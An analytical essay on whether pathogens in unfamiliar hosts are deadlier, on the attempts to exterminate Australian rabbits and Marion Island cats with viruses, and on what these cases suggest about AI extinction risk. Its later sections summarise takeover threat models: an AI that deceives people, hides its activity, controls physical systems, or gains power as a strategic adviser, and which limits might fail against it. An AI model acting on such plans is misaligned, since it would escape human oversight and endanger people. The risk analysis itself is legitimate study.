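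Galen and colleagues suggest that some of these infections are dead ends, in which the parasite can't complete its life cycle in the wrong bird but triggers a fatal immune reaction. If so, a parasite doesn't have to be good at infecting a host to kill it. Selection also does nothing to make the parasite less harmful to that host, as with West Nile virus in people.

However, many of the dead birds lived in zoos, aviaries or rehabilitation centres. Zoos keep species from other continents that may have no close relatives among the local birds, and they are much more likely than a forest ranger to find out why a bird died. Some of the link between distance and death could therefore come from where people investigate bird deaths.

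### Viruses that reach people

The human evidence is more mixed. In *Host phylogenetic distance drives trends in virus virulence and transmissibility*, Guth, Visher and colleagues (2019) studied viruses that people catch from other mammals without an insect carrying them. Viruses from mammals more distantly related to humans killed a larger share of patients and spread less well between people. When Guth and a partly different team repeated the work in 2022 with insect-borne viruses and viruses from birds, evolutionary distance from humans no longer helped predict the share of patients who died.

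One reason may be that the distances were crude. There were only six values for nine groups of animals, and bats shared theirs with four other groups. Another is that viruses from birds, the most distant group, were not unusually deadly. A mammal's body may be so different from a bird's that a virus adapted to birds can hardly multiply there. If so, harm would rise with distance up to a point and then fall.

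Bats were the outlier, the source of more than two-thirds of the viruses that kill over half of the people they infect. Brook, Rozins and colleagues (2023), in *Reservoir host immunology and life history shape virulence evolution in zoonotic viruses*, agree that a host's evolutionary distance from humans cannot fully explain this. A possible explanation is that bats tolerate infection unusually well, so fast-multiplying viruses can evolve in them without killing them. Such a virus then does great damage in a less tolerant species. On this view, a virus from an equally distant but less tolerant animal would be less dangerous.

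Viruses from cattle, pigs and camels had the lowest death rates in people, other things being equal. Long contact may have given people some immunity to livestock diseases, which would support the idea that familiarity protects. But researchers also study livestock closely, so they may find more of the mild viruses that livestock carry. Viruses from less familiar animals would then look deadlier partly because researchers have missed the mild ones.

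The case fatality rate itself depends on two things, as Guth and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper:

case fatality rate = death rate ÷ (death rate + clearance rate)

The clearance rate is how quickly infected people get rid of the infection. If 2% of patients who are still infected die each day and 18% clear the infection, 10% eventually die. If the immune system handles the infection badly and only 2% clear it each day, half eventually die, even though the daily risk of death is the same. So an unfamiliar pathogen can be deadlier because it does more damage, because the body takes longer to remove it, or for both reasons.

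The viruses that killed more than 75% of patients spread least between people. Total deaths depended much more on spread than on fatality rate. Six viruses that travel mainly in respiratory droplets accounted for over 85% of the deaths in the 2022 data. The virus that causes Covid-19 had killed more than 4 million people by July 2021, although its case fatality rate was about 2%. A virus can also kill many people without spreading between them if they keep catching it from animals, as they do with rabies from dogs and Hantaan virus from field mice.

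### An experiment that counts the failures

Studies of sick animals and studies of patients both mostly miss infections that do little or no harm. Longdon and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2015 study by infecting flies deliberately. They pricked 2,967 flies from 48 species with a needle carrying a virus of the common fruit fly, then counted the deaths over 20 days.

In some species, the virus caused no extra deaths. In two others, it killed about 90% of the flies within four days. The death rate in the fruit fly that the virus came from was in the middle, and death rates neither rose nor fell with evolutionary distance from that species.

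Closely related species had similar death rates, though, and the flies' family tree explained about 75% of the variation between species. The groups most vulnerable to the virus were scattered across the tree. *Varying phylogenetic signal in susceptibility to four bacterial pathogens* found a similar pattern in 36 fly species, which was strong for three of the bacteria and weaker for the fourth.

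The results for flies and farm animals may be compatible, because the two studies measured different things. The fly experiment included every injected fly, even those in which the virus hardly multiplied, while the farm reports included only diagnosed animals. If unfamiliarity makes an infection less likely to take hold but more dangerous when it does, we would expect a clear trend in the farm reports but not necessarily in the flies.

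The farm result may also reflect uneven detection. Vets may look for a disease routinely in its usual hosts and find many mild cases, but consider it in an unusual host only after animals start dying. The fly experiment is limited because it used one virus, whose full range of wild hosts is unknown, and injected it, bypassing the barriers that stop most natural infections.

One virus of flies is an exception to the idea that deadly infections spread poorly. When researchers put a dead infected fly in a vial with the eggs of healthy flies, the virus turned up in 80% of the vials once the young had grown. Living adults passed it to other adults in only 11% of vials. If a virus can spread from corpses, killing its host may not reduce its spread.

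### One fungus on two continents

White-nose syndrome is the closest thing to a natural experiment on unfamiliarity in wild mammals. The fungus that causes it has destroyed bat populations across whole regions of North America, but European bats live with the same fungus, which suggests that the fungus alone doesn't explain the North American deaths.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the bats belong to different species and hibernate in different places. McCallum and colleagues report that a population's survival seems to depend on the temperature and humidity where the bats hibernate and on traits of the bats. All North American bats were presumably new to the fungus, so unfamiliarity can't explain why only some populations survive.

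We also see only the European bats that survived. When the fungus first reached them, or first became dangerous, it may have wiped out the most vulnerable species and left those that could already cope. In that case, familiarity with the fungus would mainly be a sign that the vulnerable species had already died out, rather than a protection. Alternatively, European bats may have evolved better defences. Either history would leave Europe with bats that tolerate the fungus today, but the two have very different implications for a species that is meeting it now.

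### Old diseases that stayed deadly

Long exposure to a disease does not reliably make it mild. Smallpox was still a serious illness in Europe in the eighteenth century, and both it and measles went on killing Europeans until vaccines arrived. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* gives a single death rate of about 30% for both diseases. That is plausible for smallpox but much too high for measles in a population as well fed as the Faroese, who lost under 3% of those infected. The plague bacterium has an even longer history in Europe, where it was infecting people at least 5,100 years ago, yet it still caused devastating epidemics there in the Middle Ages and later.

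Once its mother's antibodies had faded, a child born in London in 1700 had no more acquired immunity to smallpox than one born in Mexico in 1500, though it did have immune adults around it. A catastrophic epidemic was less likely in a population familiar with smallpox, but the disease was still dangerous to catch.

Inherited resistance may have increased in some cases. Leprosy declined in Europe in the sixteenth century, although ancient DNA shows no sign that the bacterium had become less harmful. Some researchers conclude that Europeans had evolved better defences. The decline could also have happened by chance, and nobody has identified how such a defence would have worked.

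### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms, including these pathogens and their hosts, build their proteins and DNA from the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite set. In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and a large group of scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extremely dangerous, and argued that nobody should make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe.

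Their main worry is that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror-image microbes. The clearance rate in the formula above could then fall close to zero, and even an infection that did little damage each day might eventually kill most of its victims.

A mirror bacterium might not be able to live in a body, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness. Bird viruses also suggest that a pathogen can be too different from its host to thrive, but they are weak evidence here because viruses depend on the host's cells to copy them, whereas many bacteria can multiply without entering a cell. The history of host jumps can't settle the question, because no host has ever encountered a mirror bacterium.

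### Average harm and the range of outcomes

Whether unfamiliar pathogens do more harm on average depends on which encounters we count. Suppose 100 unfamiliar pathogens reach a new species. Ninety fail to infect it, eight each kill 1% of the animals exposed to them, and two each kill 60%.

| Which pathogens we count | Average share of exposed animals killed |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.3% |
| The 10 that cause infections | 12.8% |
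| The 2 that become famous | 60% |

If a typical familiar disease kills 3% of the animals exposed to it, these unfamiliar pathogens are on average less than half as dangerous in the top row, about four times as dangerous in the middle row, and twenty times as dangerous in the bottom row. The numbers are invented, but real comparisons have the same problem. Virgin-soil epidemics belong in the bottom row, the farm reports fall somewhere around the middle row, and nobody has the data for the top row.

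The evidence that novelty widens the range of outcomes is stronger. One virus killed from 0% to 89% of the flies, depending on the species. At El Copé, one fungus eliminated 30 amphibian species while other species in the same forest survived. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, a review of diseases that people catch from animals, also reports that new ones vary widely in how harmful they are and how well they spread. Familiar diseases can be terrible too, but people usually already know how harmful they are.

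Among infections serious enough to be diagnosed, unfamiliar pathogens probably do more harm on average than familiar ones, although some of the difference may come from overlooking mild cases. Across all encounters, they may well do less harm on average, because so many of them fail to infect the new host. A species that encounters an unfamiliar pathogen will most likely be fine, but it has a small chance of suffering something far worse than its familiar diseases.

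## What happened when people released diseases to destroy animal populations?

Most pathogens fail in a new host, but people who want to get rid of a pest can look for a pathogen that succeeds. In 1950 Australian researchers released a virus that killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, yet Australia still has rabbits. On Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, another virus killed most of the cats, and hunters and trappers then removed the rest.

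### Myxomatosis in Australia

Settlers brought wild rabbits from Britain to Australia in 1859, and they spread across the continent, ruining crops and pasture. By 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions of rabbits, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015).

The myxoma virus causes a harmless skin lump in its usual host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti. Mosquitoes carry the virus from the lump to other animals. In European rabbits, the species that had overrun Australia, the virus spreads through the whole body and causes a lethal disease, myxomatosis. The strain the Australians released killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits.

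Field releases of myxoma virus among Australian rabbits in the 1930s achieved little because researchers had chosen very dry country without mosquitoes to spread it. In 1950 they infected rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, where the virus again spread poorly and appeared to die out. It reappeared in December, after floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and swept through much of south-eastern Australia that summer. Landholders probably helped by moving infected rabbits. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the virus spread across the rabbits' whole Australian range within five years.

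Nobody managed to measure the first crash. Observers drove for days through country that had been full of rabbits and saw only occasional survivors. They guessed that tens of millions of the continent's hundreds of millions of rabbits had died. That is well below 99%, but the first epidemic reached only part of the continent, and some local populations lost 99% to 100% of their rabbits.

### Fenner's tests

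The Australian virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues could measure evolution as it happened, because they still had the original virus and could get laboratory rabbits whose ancestors had never been exposed to it. They tested the virus and the rabbits separately.

To see how the virus was changing, researchers collected samples from the wild, injected each into five or six laboratory rabbits, and recorded how many died and how quickly. Within two years of the release, slightly milder strains had become dominant, although they still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits. For about the next 30 years, the most common strains killed 70% to 95%. A rabbit that took weeks to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus, as the trade-off theory of virulence would predict. The mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them.

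*Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits* (1958) describes Fenner and Marshall's tests of the rabbits. Each year they caught young wild rabbits between outbreaks, raised them in the laboratory until they were about four months old, and injected them with the same batch of KM13, a slightly weakened strain from the field. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the death rate from KM13 fell from 90% to 26% over seven annual epidemics, or about seven rabbit generations. The rabbits tested had no immunity from an earlier infection, so their greater resistance was probably inherited.

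This doesn't mean that three-quarters of those rabbits would have survived the virus that people had released in 1950. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, compared tests that used different strains by putting the viruses and the rabbits on one scale. Its unit is the standard deviation of a bell curve:

share of rabbits killed = share of the bell curve below (virulence − resistance)

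Unselected rabbits have a resistance of 0. KM13 killed 88% of them, so its virulence is 1.2, the point below which 88% of a bell curve lies. The released strain has a virulence of 3.4. At Lake Urana, a 26% death rate from KM13 implies that the rabbits had a resistance of about 1.84. The released strain should therefore have killed 94% of them, the share of the curve below 3.4 − 1.84, or 1.56.

| Rabbits | Killed by KM13 | Killed by the released strain |
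|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 88% | over 99% |
| Lake Urana, after seven epidemics | 26% | about 94% (calculated) |
| Ouyen, Victoria, 1961 | about 5% (calculated) | 71% |

The rabbits had evolved a great deal of resistance in a few years, but the original virus would still have killed most of them. They benefited from facing mainly its milder descendants.

### Renewed virulence

As the rabbits became more resistant, their immune systems were more likely to clear a mild strain before it could spread, which gave more virulent strains an advantage. *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus* (2017) reports that most virus samples from the 1990s, unlike those from the 1950s, caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that all the tested samples from 2012 to 2015 could still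 kill laboratory rabbits suddenly, although they were less deadly in a line of rabbits with some inherited resistance.

Cooke and colleagues think the phrase "arms race" is too simple because it suggests that virus and rabbit took turns to improve. The rabbits' resistance rose quickly for about ten years, hardly changed for another ten to fifteen, and then rose sharply again. The second rise followed the introduction of European rabbit fleas, which people began releasing in 1968 to help spread the virus. Fleas can infect young rabbits in winter, when the cold makes the disease deadlier. Rabbit numbers had partly recovered from the first epidemics but fell again after the fleas arrived.

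It's unclear how deadly myxomatosis is to wild rabbits today. The campaign group Rabbit-Free Australia says in *Rabbit resistance to myxo* that the disease still kills around half of infected adults, but as of 2023 nobody had measured the rabbits' resistance for almost 30 years.

### Why the rabbits survived

The original strain killed 99.8% of the rabbits that caught it, so if 200 million had caught it, about 400,000 would have lived. Many rabbits never caught it, because the mosquitoes became less active when the weather cooled in autumn. The virus survived the winter in scattered populations, mostly ones it had missed in the summer, and spread again the following spring.

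The survivors were also well placed to breed. A female can produce four or five litters in a season, and with so few rabbits left, there was plenty of food for the young. Cooke and colleagues think this helped resistant rabbits multiply quickly in the first years. By the late 1960s, when there were more rabbits around Lake Urana, about a fifth of the young there caught myxomatosis and recovered but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger.

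Milder strains then gave partly resistant rabbits a better chance of living long enough to breed. Hot summers also helped, because rabbits are much more likely to survive these strains in warm conditions. The virus also had no good reservoir in Australia, where hares can catch it but rarely do.

Much the same happened in Europe, where a landowner released another strain in France in 1952. The wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 90% to 95% in France and 99% in Britain. Resistance evolved more slowly there, and British rabbits did not increase sharply until about 1990. Rabbits survived on two continents with different climates and different insects carrying the virus, so it is less likely that the Australian rabbits survived by luck.

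Myxomatosis was successful as pest control. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were still perhaps 5% of their earlier level in Australia's farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands.

### A second virus

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which attacks the liver, reached the Australian mainland before anyone had planned to release it there. Researchers were testing the virus in pens on Wardang Island, about 3 km off the coast of South Australia. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, a reconstruction of its spread, dates the first infections outside the pens to late September 1995 and the virus's arrival on the mainland to about 1 October. By the end of October it was killing rabbits more than 300 km away, probably because flies had carried it. The containment plan that the government had prepared failed to stop the spread.

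According to *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data*, the virus was established nationwide within a year. It cut rabbit numbers by more than 90% at first, but later monitoring found average reductions of 67% in drier areas and only 28% in wetter ones. If rangeland numbers were already down to 25% of their original level and this second virus removed two-thirds of the remaining rabbits, about 8% of the original population would be left. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different places and years.

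A farmer allegedly smuggled the virus from Australia into New Zealand in 1997. Effler (2015), in a review of the book *Australia's War against Rabbits*, mentions reports that farmers then made "rabbit smoothies" from infected animals in kitchen blenders.

A new strain of rabbit hemorrhagic disease virus was found in an Australian wild rabbit in May 2015. In *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia*, Hall, Mahar and colleagues (2015) explain that it can partly overcome immunity to the older strain. It can also kill very young rabbits, which usually resist the older strain. Australia's rabbits have faced at least three waves of new disease since 1950, including this one, and are still among the country's most important pests. Cooke and colleagues estimate that biological control of rabbits is worth well over A$1 billion a year to Australian farming, but it has to continue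 indefinitely.

### The cats of Marion Island

The best account of the Marion Island campaign is *The effects of artificial control on the feral cat Felis catus Linnaeus* (Bloomer, 1991), a thesis by one of the people who worked on it. In 1949 people brought five pet cats to the island. By 1975 the cats' descendants numbered about 2,100 and were killing some 450,000 burrowing seabirds a year, so South African scientists planned to eradicate them.

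In March 1977, people infected 96 captive cats with feline panleucopaenia, a highly contagious viral disease, and used helicopters to release them at 93 places on Marion Island over three days. The island is remote, so its feral cats had presumably had little or no contact with the virus. Van Rensburg, Skinner and van Aarde (1987) estimated in *Effects of feline panleucopaenia on the population characteristics of feral cats on Marion Island* that the population fell from 3,409 in 1977 to 615 in 1982, a loss of 82%.

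The 1977 estimate may be a projection rather than a fresh count. The population grew from five cats to 2,139 in the 26 years to 1975, or about 26% a year, and two more years at that rate gives almost exactly the 1977 figure. Even measured from the 1975 figure, the population had fallen by 71%.

By 1982 the virus was losing its effect. The population had shrunk by an average of 29% a year since the release, but that year it shrank by only 8%. The cats also had lower levels of antibodies to the virus, a sign that fewer were catching it. At 8% a year, 615 cats would have taken about 77 years to fall to one. The researchers thought the population was already stabilising.

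Full-scale hunting began in 1986, after the organisers had waited three years for reports and funding. Pairs of hunters crossed the island at night with spotlights and shotguns. In four years they shot 872 cats, more than the whole population of 1982, so the cats must have been replacing many of their losses. As the cats became scarce, hunting worked less well, and the team added steel traps in 1989 and poisoned chicken carcasses in May 1991.

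Hunters shot the last cat they saw on Marion Island in January 1991, and trappers caught the last one in July. *Final eradication of feral cats from sub-Antarctic Marion Island, southern Indian Ocean* (Bester et al., 2000) reports no sign of cats in the following eight years.

### A pathogen within a plan

The planners on Marion Island knew before they released the virus that it would leave some cats alive. They wanted it to reduce the population enough for hunters to deal with, and they expected hunting to be only partly effective as well. When one method stopped working, they could try another. A virus spreads only through its hosts' contacts, but the hunters could go wherever someone had recently seen a cat. They sometimes left an area alone for up to a month so that cats would move back in.

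It's less certain that they needed the virus. Bloomer considered hunting ineffective against the original population, which was large and growing fast. But in the 1970s, hunters working by day had killed a cat every 2.64 hours. At that rate, the 14,725 hours later spent hunting would have killed about 5,600 cats, enough to outpace the population's growth at first. The rate would have dropped as cats became scarce, so hunting alone might still have failed, but these figures suggest that the virus may have mainly saved time and money.

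Planning doesn't always lead to eradication either. Australians followed the first virus with mass inoculations, fleas and a second virus, yet the rabbits survived. But the Australian effort aimed to control rabbits, not eradicate them, and covered a far larger area than Marion Island, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much of the difference was due to planning. The best evidence comes from Marion Island, where the decline slowed when the cats faced mainly the virus, and the last cats disappeared after people added other methods.

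Cats are much easier to eradicate from small islands. *A Review of Feral Cat Eradication on Islands* reports 48 islands from which people had removed cats, and three-quarters of them covered 5 km² or less. The largest was Marion, at 290 km². On Macquarie Island, which is less than half that size, people killed 522 cats in ten years of intermittent effort without eradicating them.

Eradicating feral cats from six large islands took an average of 543 person-days per 10 km², according to a figure cited in *South Africa’s Marion Island is still the largest from which feral cats have been eradicated*, from ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels. At that rate, clearing cats from an area the size of Australia would take more than 400 million person-days. Rabbits would probably be harder because they are so numerous and breed so quickly. The sea also kept new cats from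 reaching Marion Island after the last one died, whereas rabbits in any part of Australia that hunters missed could spread back into the rest.

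## What do people infer from these cases about AI?

People use this kind of history to argue both sides of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Some say it could not, because people, like Australia's rabbits, are too numerous and spread out to exterminate. Others say it could, because a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Both arguments concern an AI system that acts against the people defending against it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two ways this might happen: people could use a very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

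### The RAND report

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed.

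The team then tried to prove itself wrong by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. It did not consider whether an AI would try, and it excluded any disaster that left enough survivors to rebuild the population.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and Vermeer expects some people to survive the nuclear winter.

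Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill 99.99995% of them. The myxoma virus killed 99.8% of infected rabbits, and a disease that deadly would leave 16 million people alive even if it infected everyone.

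However, the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was the attack rate, because some communities would cut themselves off. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8 million would survive no matter how deadly the pathogens were. The AI would have to reach those people another way, as the hunters did with the last cats on Marion Island. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

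Climate change was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred megatons of them might. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes overall that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI, but not impossible.

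He lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build one that has them, perhaps unintentionally.

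The first requirement is reasonable for the three methods RAND studied, because each would take a long and deliberate effort. It's less convincing as a general rule, because people can cause an extinction without intending to, as happened with Maclear's rat after they brought black rats to Christmas Island.

The report also acknowledges that a surviving population might not last. Survivors of a societal collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on towns that a pathogen had missed.

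### Replies to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory responded a month later with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI seeking power would only need to make resistance seem hopeless, not kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take its time and cause extinction by any method.

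The example makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered partly because of the deaths in Rotterdam, but also because the German army had already invaded and could have bombed more cities. The occupation ended after five years because Germany's enemies elsewhere kept fighting. An AI could lose control of a single country in the same way, but if it controlled the whole world, there would be no outside enemies left to fight it.

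A commenter accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its analysis to extinction. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it does little to support the report's policy advice. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Anyone deciding whether to shut it down also needs to know how likely people are to lose control of AI and survive, which the team left out.

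The Observatory also asks why an AI smarter than any person would choose one of three methods that people have already thought of. This question weakens RAND's reassurance, but it isn't evidence that a fourth method exists. In its reply, the Observatory concedes that calculations can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios.

Another objection is that RAND assumed an AI would need capable robots to spread a pathogen, when it could hire or deceive people instead. This may be a misreading, since the report allows for either robots or human help, according to The Sociable's summary.

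### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the alarming argument in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that small forces have sometimes conquered huge regions with technology and strategy only somewhat better than their opponents'. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

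| Commander | European soldiers | What they took | Epidemic during the conquest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 at first | Aztec Empire | yes |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca Empire | yes |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | no |

Cortés and Pizarro each got close to an emperor by appearing to come in peace, took him hostage and gave orders through him. They recruited local people who resented their rulers, and later turned on some of their allies. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have done the same, so he thinks technology was only part of the explanation. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese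 had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast.

One writer infers that an AI might be able to take power without robot armies or miraculous weapons. It could advise one side in a human conflict, help that side win, and end up as the real ruler because its followers would put down anyone who resisted.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the conquistadors' experience to AI. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence could make up for this. That may be true, but the conquistadors' success doesn't show it, since by his own account their advantage was experience, not intelligence.

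The size of Cortés's force is also misleading. By the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two armies may have been about the same size. The surprising part is that a few hundred foreigners came to lead one side in a war between the peoples of Mexico and then ruled both sides. This is still worrying because an AI might also gain followers, but the AI would need to find people with grievances who were willing to help.

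### Did disease do the conquerors' work?

One objection is that smallpox defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. If so, their defeat shows how destructive epidemics can be, but it is very little evidence of what clever strategists can do.

On Mexico, Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the capital. The disease also killed Cortés's native allies, and there were still enough defenders to fight hard at the end. He thinks disease mattered mostly because it caused chaos that the Spanish could exploit.

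Simple numbers seem to support him. If 500 Spaniards faced 5 million people, they were outnumbered 10,000 to one, and still 6,000 to one if smallpox then killed 40% of the population. But a society that loses 40% of its people may lose much more than 40% of its strength, because commanders die, harvests fail and nobody knows who is in charge. Historians would need to compare other societies that suffered similar losses to find out how much more.

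Disease probably mattered more in Peru. A plague and a civil war were already under way when Pizarro arrived. Before reading the histories in depth, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that he would find the disease had reduced the number of native troops and helped start the civil war. Pizarro won by ambush and kidnapping, but if the disease did start the war, his task could have been far harder without the epidemic.

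The Portuguese are the best test because plague and civil war played no part in Albuquerque's success in the Indian Ocean. Some of his enemies even had more cannons than he did. So a small force can succeed without the help of an epidemic.

But Albuquerque wanted to take ports rather than empires, and he had more support from home than the two Spaniards. In both cases where a small force took an empire, an epidemic struck at about the same time. The Portuguese case therefore supports the weaker claim that a few ships and soldiers can seize valuable positions from much larger powers. The case also depends on Kokotajlo's account, and he says he had never heard of Albuquerque before the morning he began the essay. He later read several histories and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

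The British East India Company may be a better example. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for AI risk written with extensive help from AI, includes it. The company began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to rule large parts of India. Smallpox was as familiar there as in Europe, so disease can't explain the company's success. The takeover was also much slower than those in Mexico and Peru. A slower takeover would give people more time to notice and resist, though Indian rulers had that time and still lost.

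The catalogue adds many more cases, including the Norman conquest of England and the European division of Africa. These cases show that weaker parties have lost control to stronger ones many times, but not how often this happens, because the catalogue collects cases that fit its argument and doesn't count failed invasions. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't choose his cases selectively, because all three conquerors came from the same small region and period, but he doesn't count failed expeditions either.

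Some cases also support the opposite conclusion. In the catalogue, Australia's rabbits are an example of a small invasion that became unstoppable. But the rabbits have also survived decades of attacks by people, who are far more intelligent than they are.

### Which cases does AI belong with?

Forecasters call a group of comparable past events a reference class. They use how often something happened in that group as a first estimate, then adjust it for the particular case. To predict whether a new restaurant will last five years, for example, they might start with the share of restaurants that do. The method is harder to apply to an AI that surpasses people at most tasks, because nobody has built one and it's unclear which past events are comparable.

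Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, from 2023, tries several classes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Here are some of his estimates of the risk of human extinction over fifty years:

| AI compared with | Average estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
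| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Newly dominant species, such as humans | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The species class includes large animals that died out soon after humans reached them, and island birds that invasive mammals destroyed. Estimates for this class vary so widely that the type of average matters too. The 6.7% figure is an ordinary weighted average, which a few high estimates can pull up. A geometric average, which gives them less influence, is 0.5%.

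The figure for inventions depends on very little data. No invention has caused human extinction, so simply counting past cases would give a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that avoids this by starting from a guess and lowering it after each harmless case. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives

estimated risk = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions would give a risk of about 6%, and counting 81 would give 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many inventions seem threatening enough to include. Survivorship bias also affects this record.

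Comparing AI with a disease doesn't narrow the range of extinction estimates, because the relevant rate depends on how much damage the AI has already done. For an AI that has only just appeared, it is the share of new pathogens that wipe out their host species, which is unknown and may be tiny. If the AI has already done enormous damage, the rate is closer to 42%, the share of hard-hit amphibian species that chytrid fungi may have driven extinct.

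Other human species might be a closer match, because they competed with our ancestors for food and land. Every other human species that was alive when ours appeared has since disappeared. But climate change may explain many of these losses, and some of these people had children with our ancestors instead of simply dying out.

Freitas-Groff combined his classes in different ways and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He calls the exercise rough. It dates from 2023, so the class of AI systems so far would now include three more years of incidents.

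Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has complained that people use reference classes to end conversations. Freitas-Groff agrees that they should be a starting point.

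His reply defends the method better than it defends the final numbers. The table shows that people who expect AI to resemble a new dominant species should worry much more than people who expect it to resemble an asteroid or a bioterrorist attack. But it doesn't show which expectation is right, and the combined averages depend on how much weight Freitas-Groff chose to give each class.

### Losing control without dying out

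Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans an AI would control, and his averages were much higher, at 16% to 26%. Such control need not be harmful, since the AI might use the resources as people wish. Even so, the gap suggests that an AI could transform or dominate the world without killing everyone.

The rarity of extinction by disease is therefore not evidence about whether people will keep control of AI. The Mixe of Mexico survived the epidemics but still came under Spanish rule, and their case would count as a success if we looked only at extinctions. Likewise, even if RAND's finding that people are hard to exterminate is correct, people could still spend centuries ruled by an AI they couldn't remove.

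Lasting control by an AI could also make extinction more likely in the long run. If an AI in charge of the world had a 0.1% chance each year of causing human extinction, people would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

Conquest doesn't always lead to extinction. The Spanish wanted labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep the people of Mexico alive, though millions still died. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a similar reason. It would lose that reason if it could maintain itself, and human survival might then depend on its goals.

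## Would the limits that stop diseases also stop an AI adversary?

Only some of the limits that stop diseases would also stop an AI adversary, and most look weaker against an AI system than against a disease. The strongest today is that AI systems run on machines that people have to power, repair and replace. Most of the limits on an AI work only if somebody notices what it is doing and acts in time, whereas a disease runs short of hosts even if nobody notices it.

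| Limit on a disease | Does it hold for an AI adversary? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spread slows as hosts thin out | Weakens | Agents can share what they find and reach distant targets |
| The pathogen depends on its victims | Holds for now | AI systems need electricity, chips and human maintenance |
| Nothing aims at the last survivors | Weakens | An AI can look for a way round an obstacle |
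| Some hosts live in refuges | Unknown | Isolated computers have failed, but nobody has tested isolated communities |
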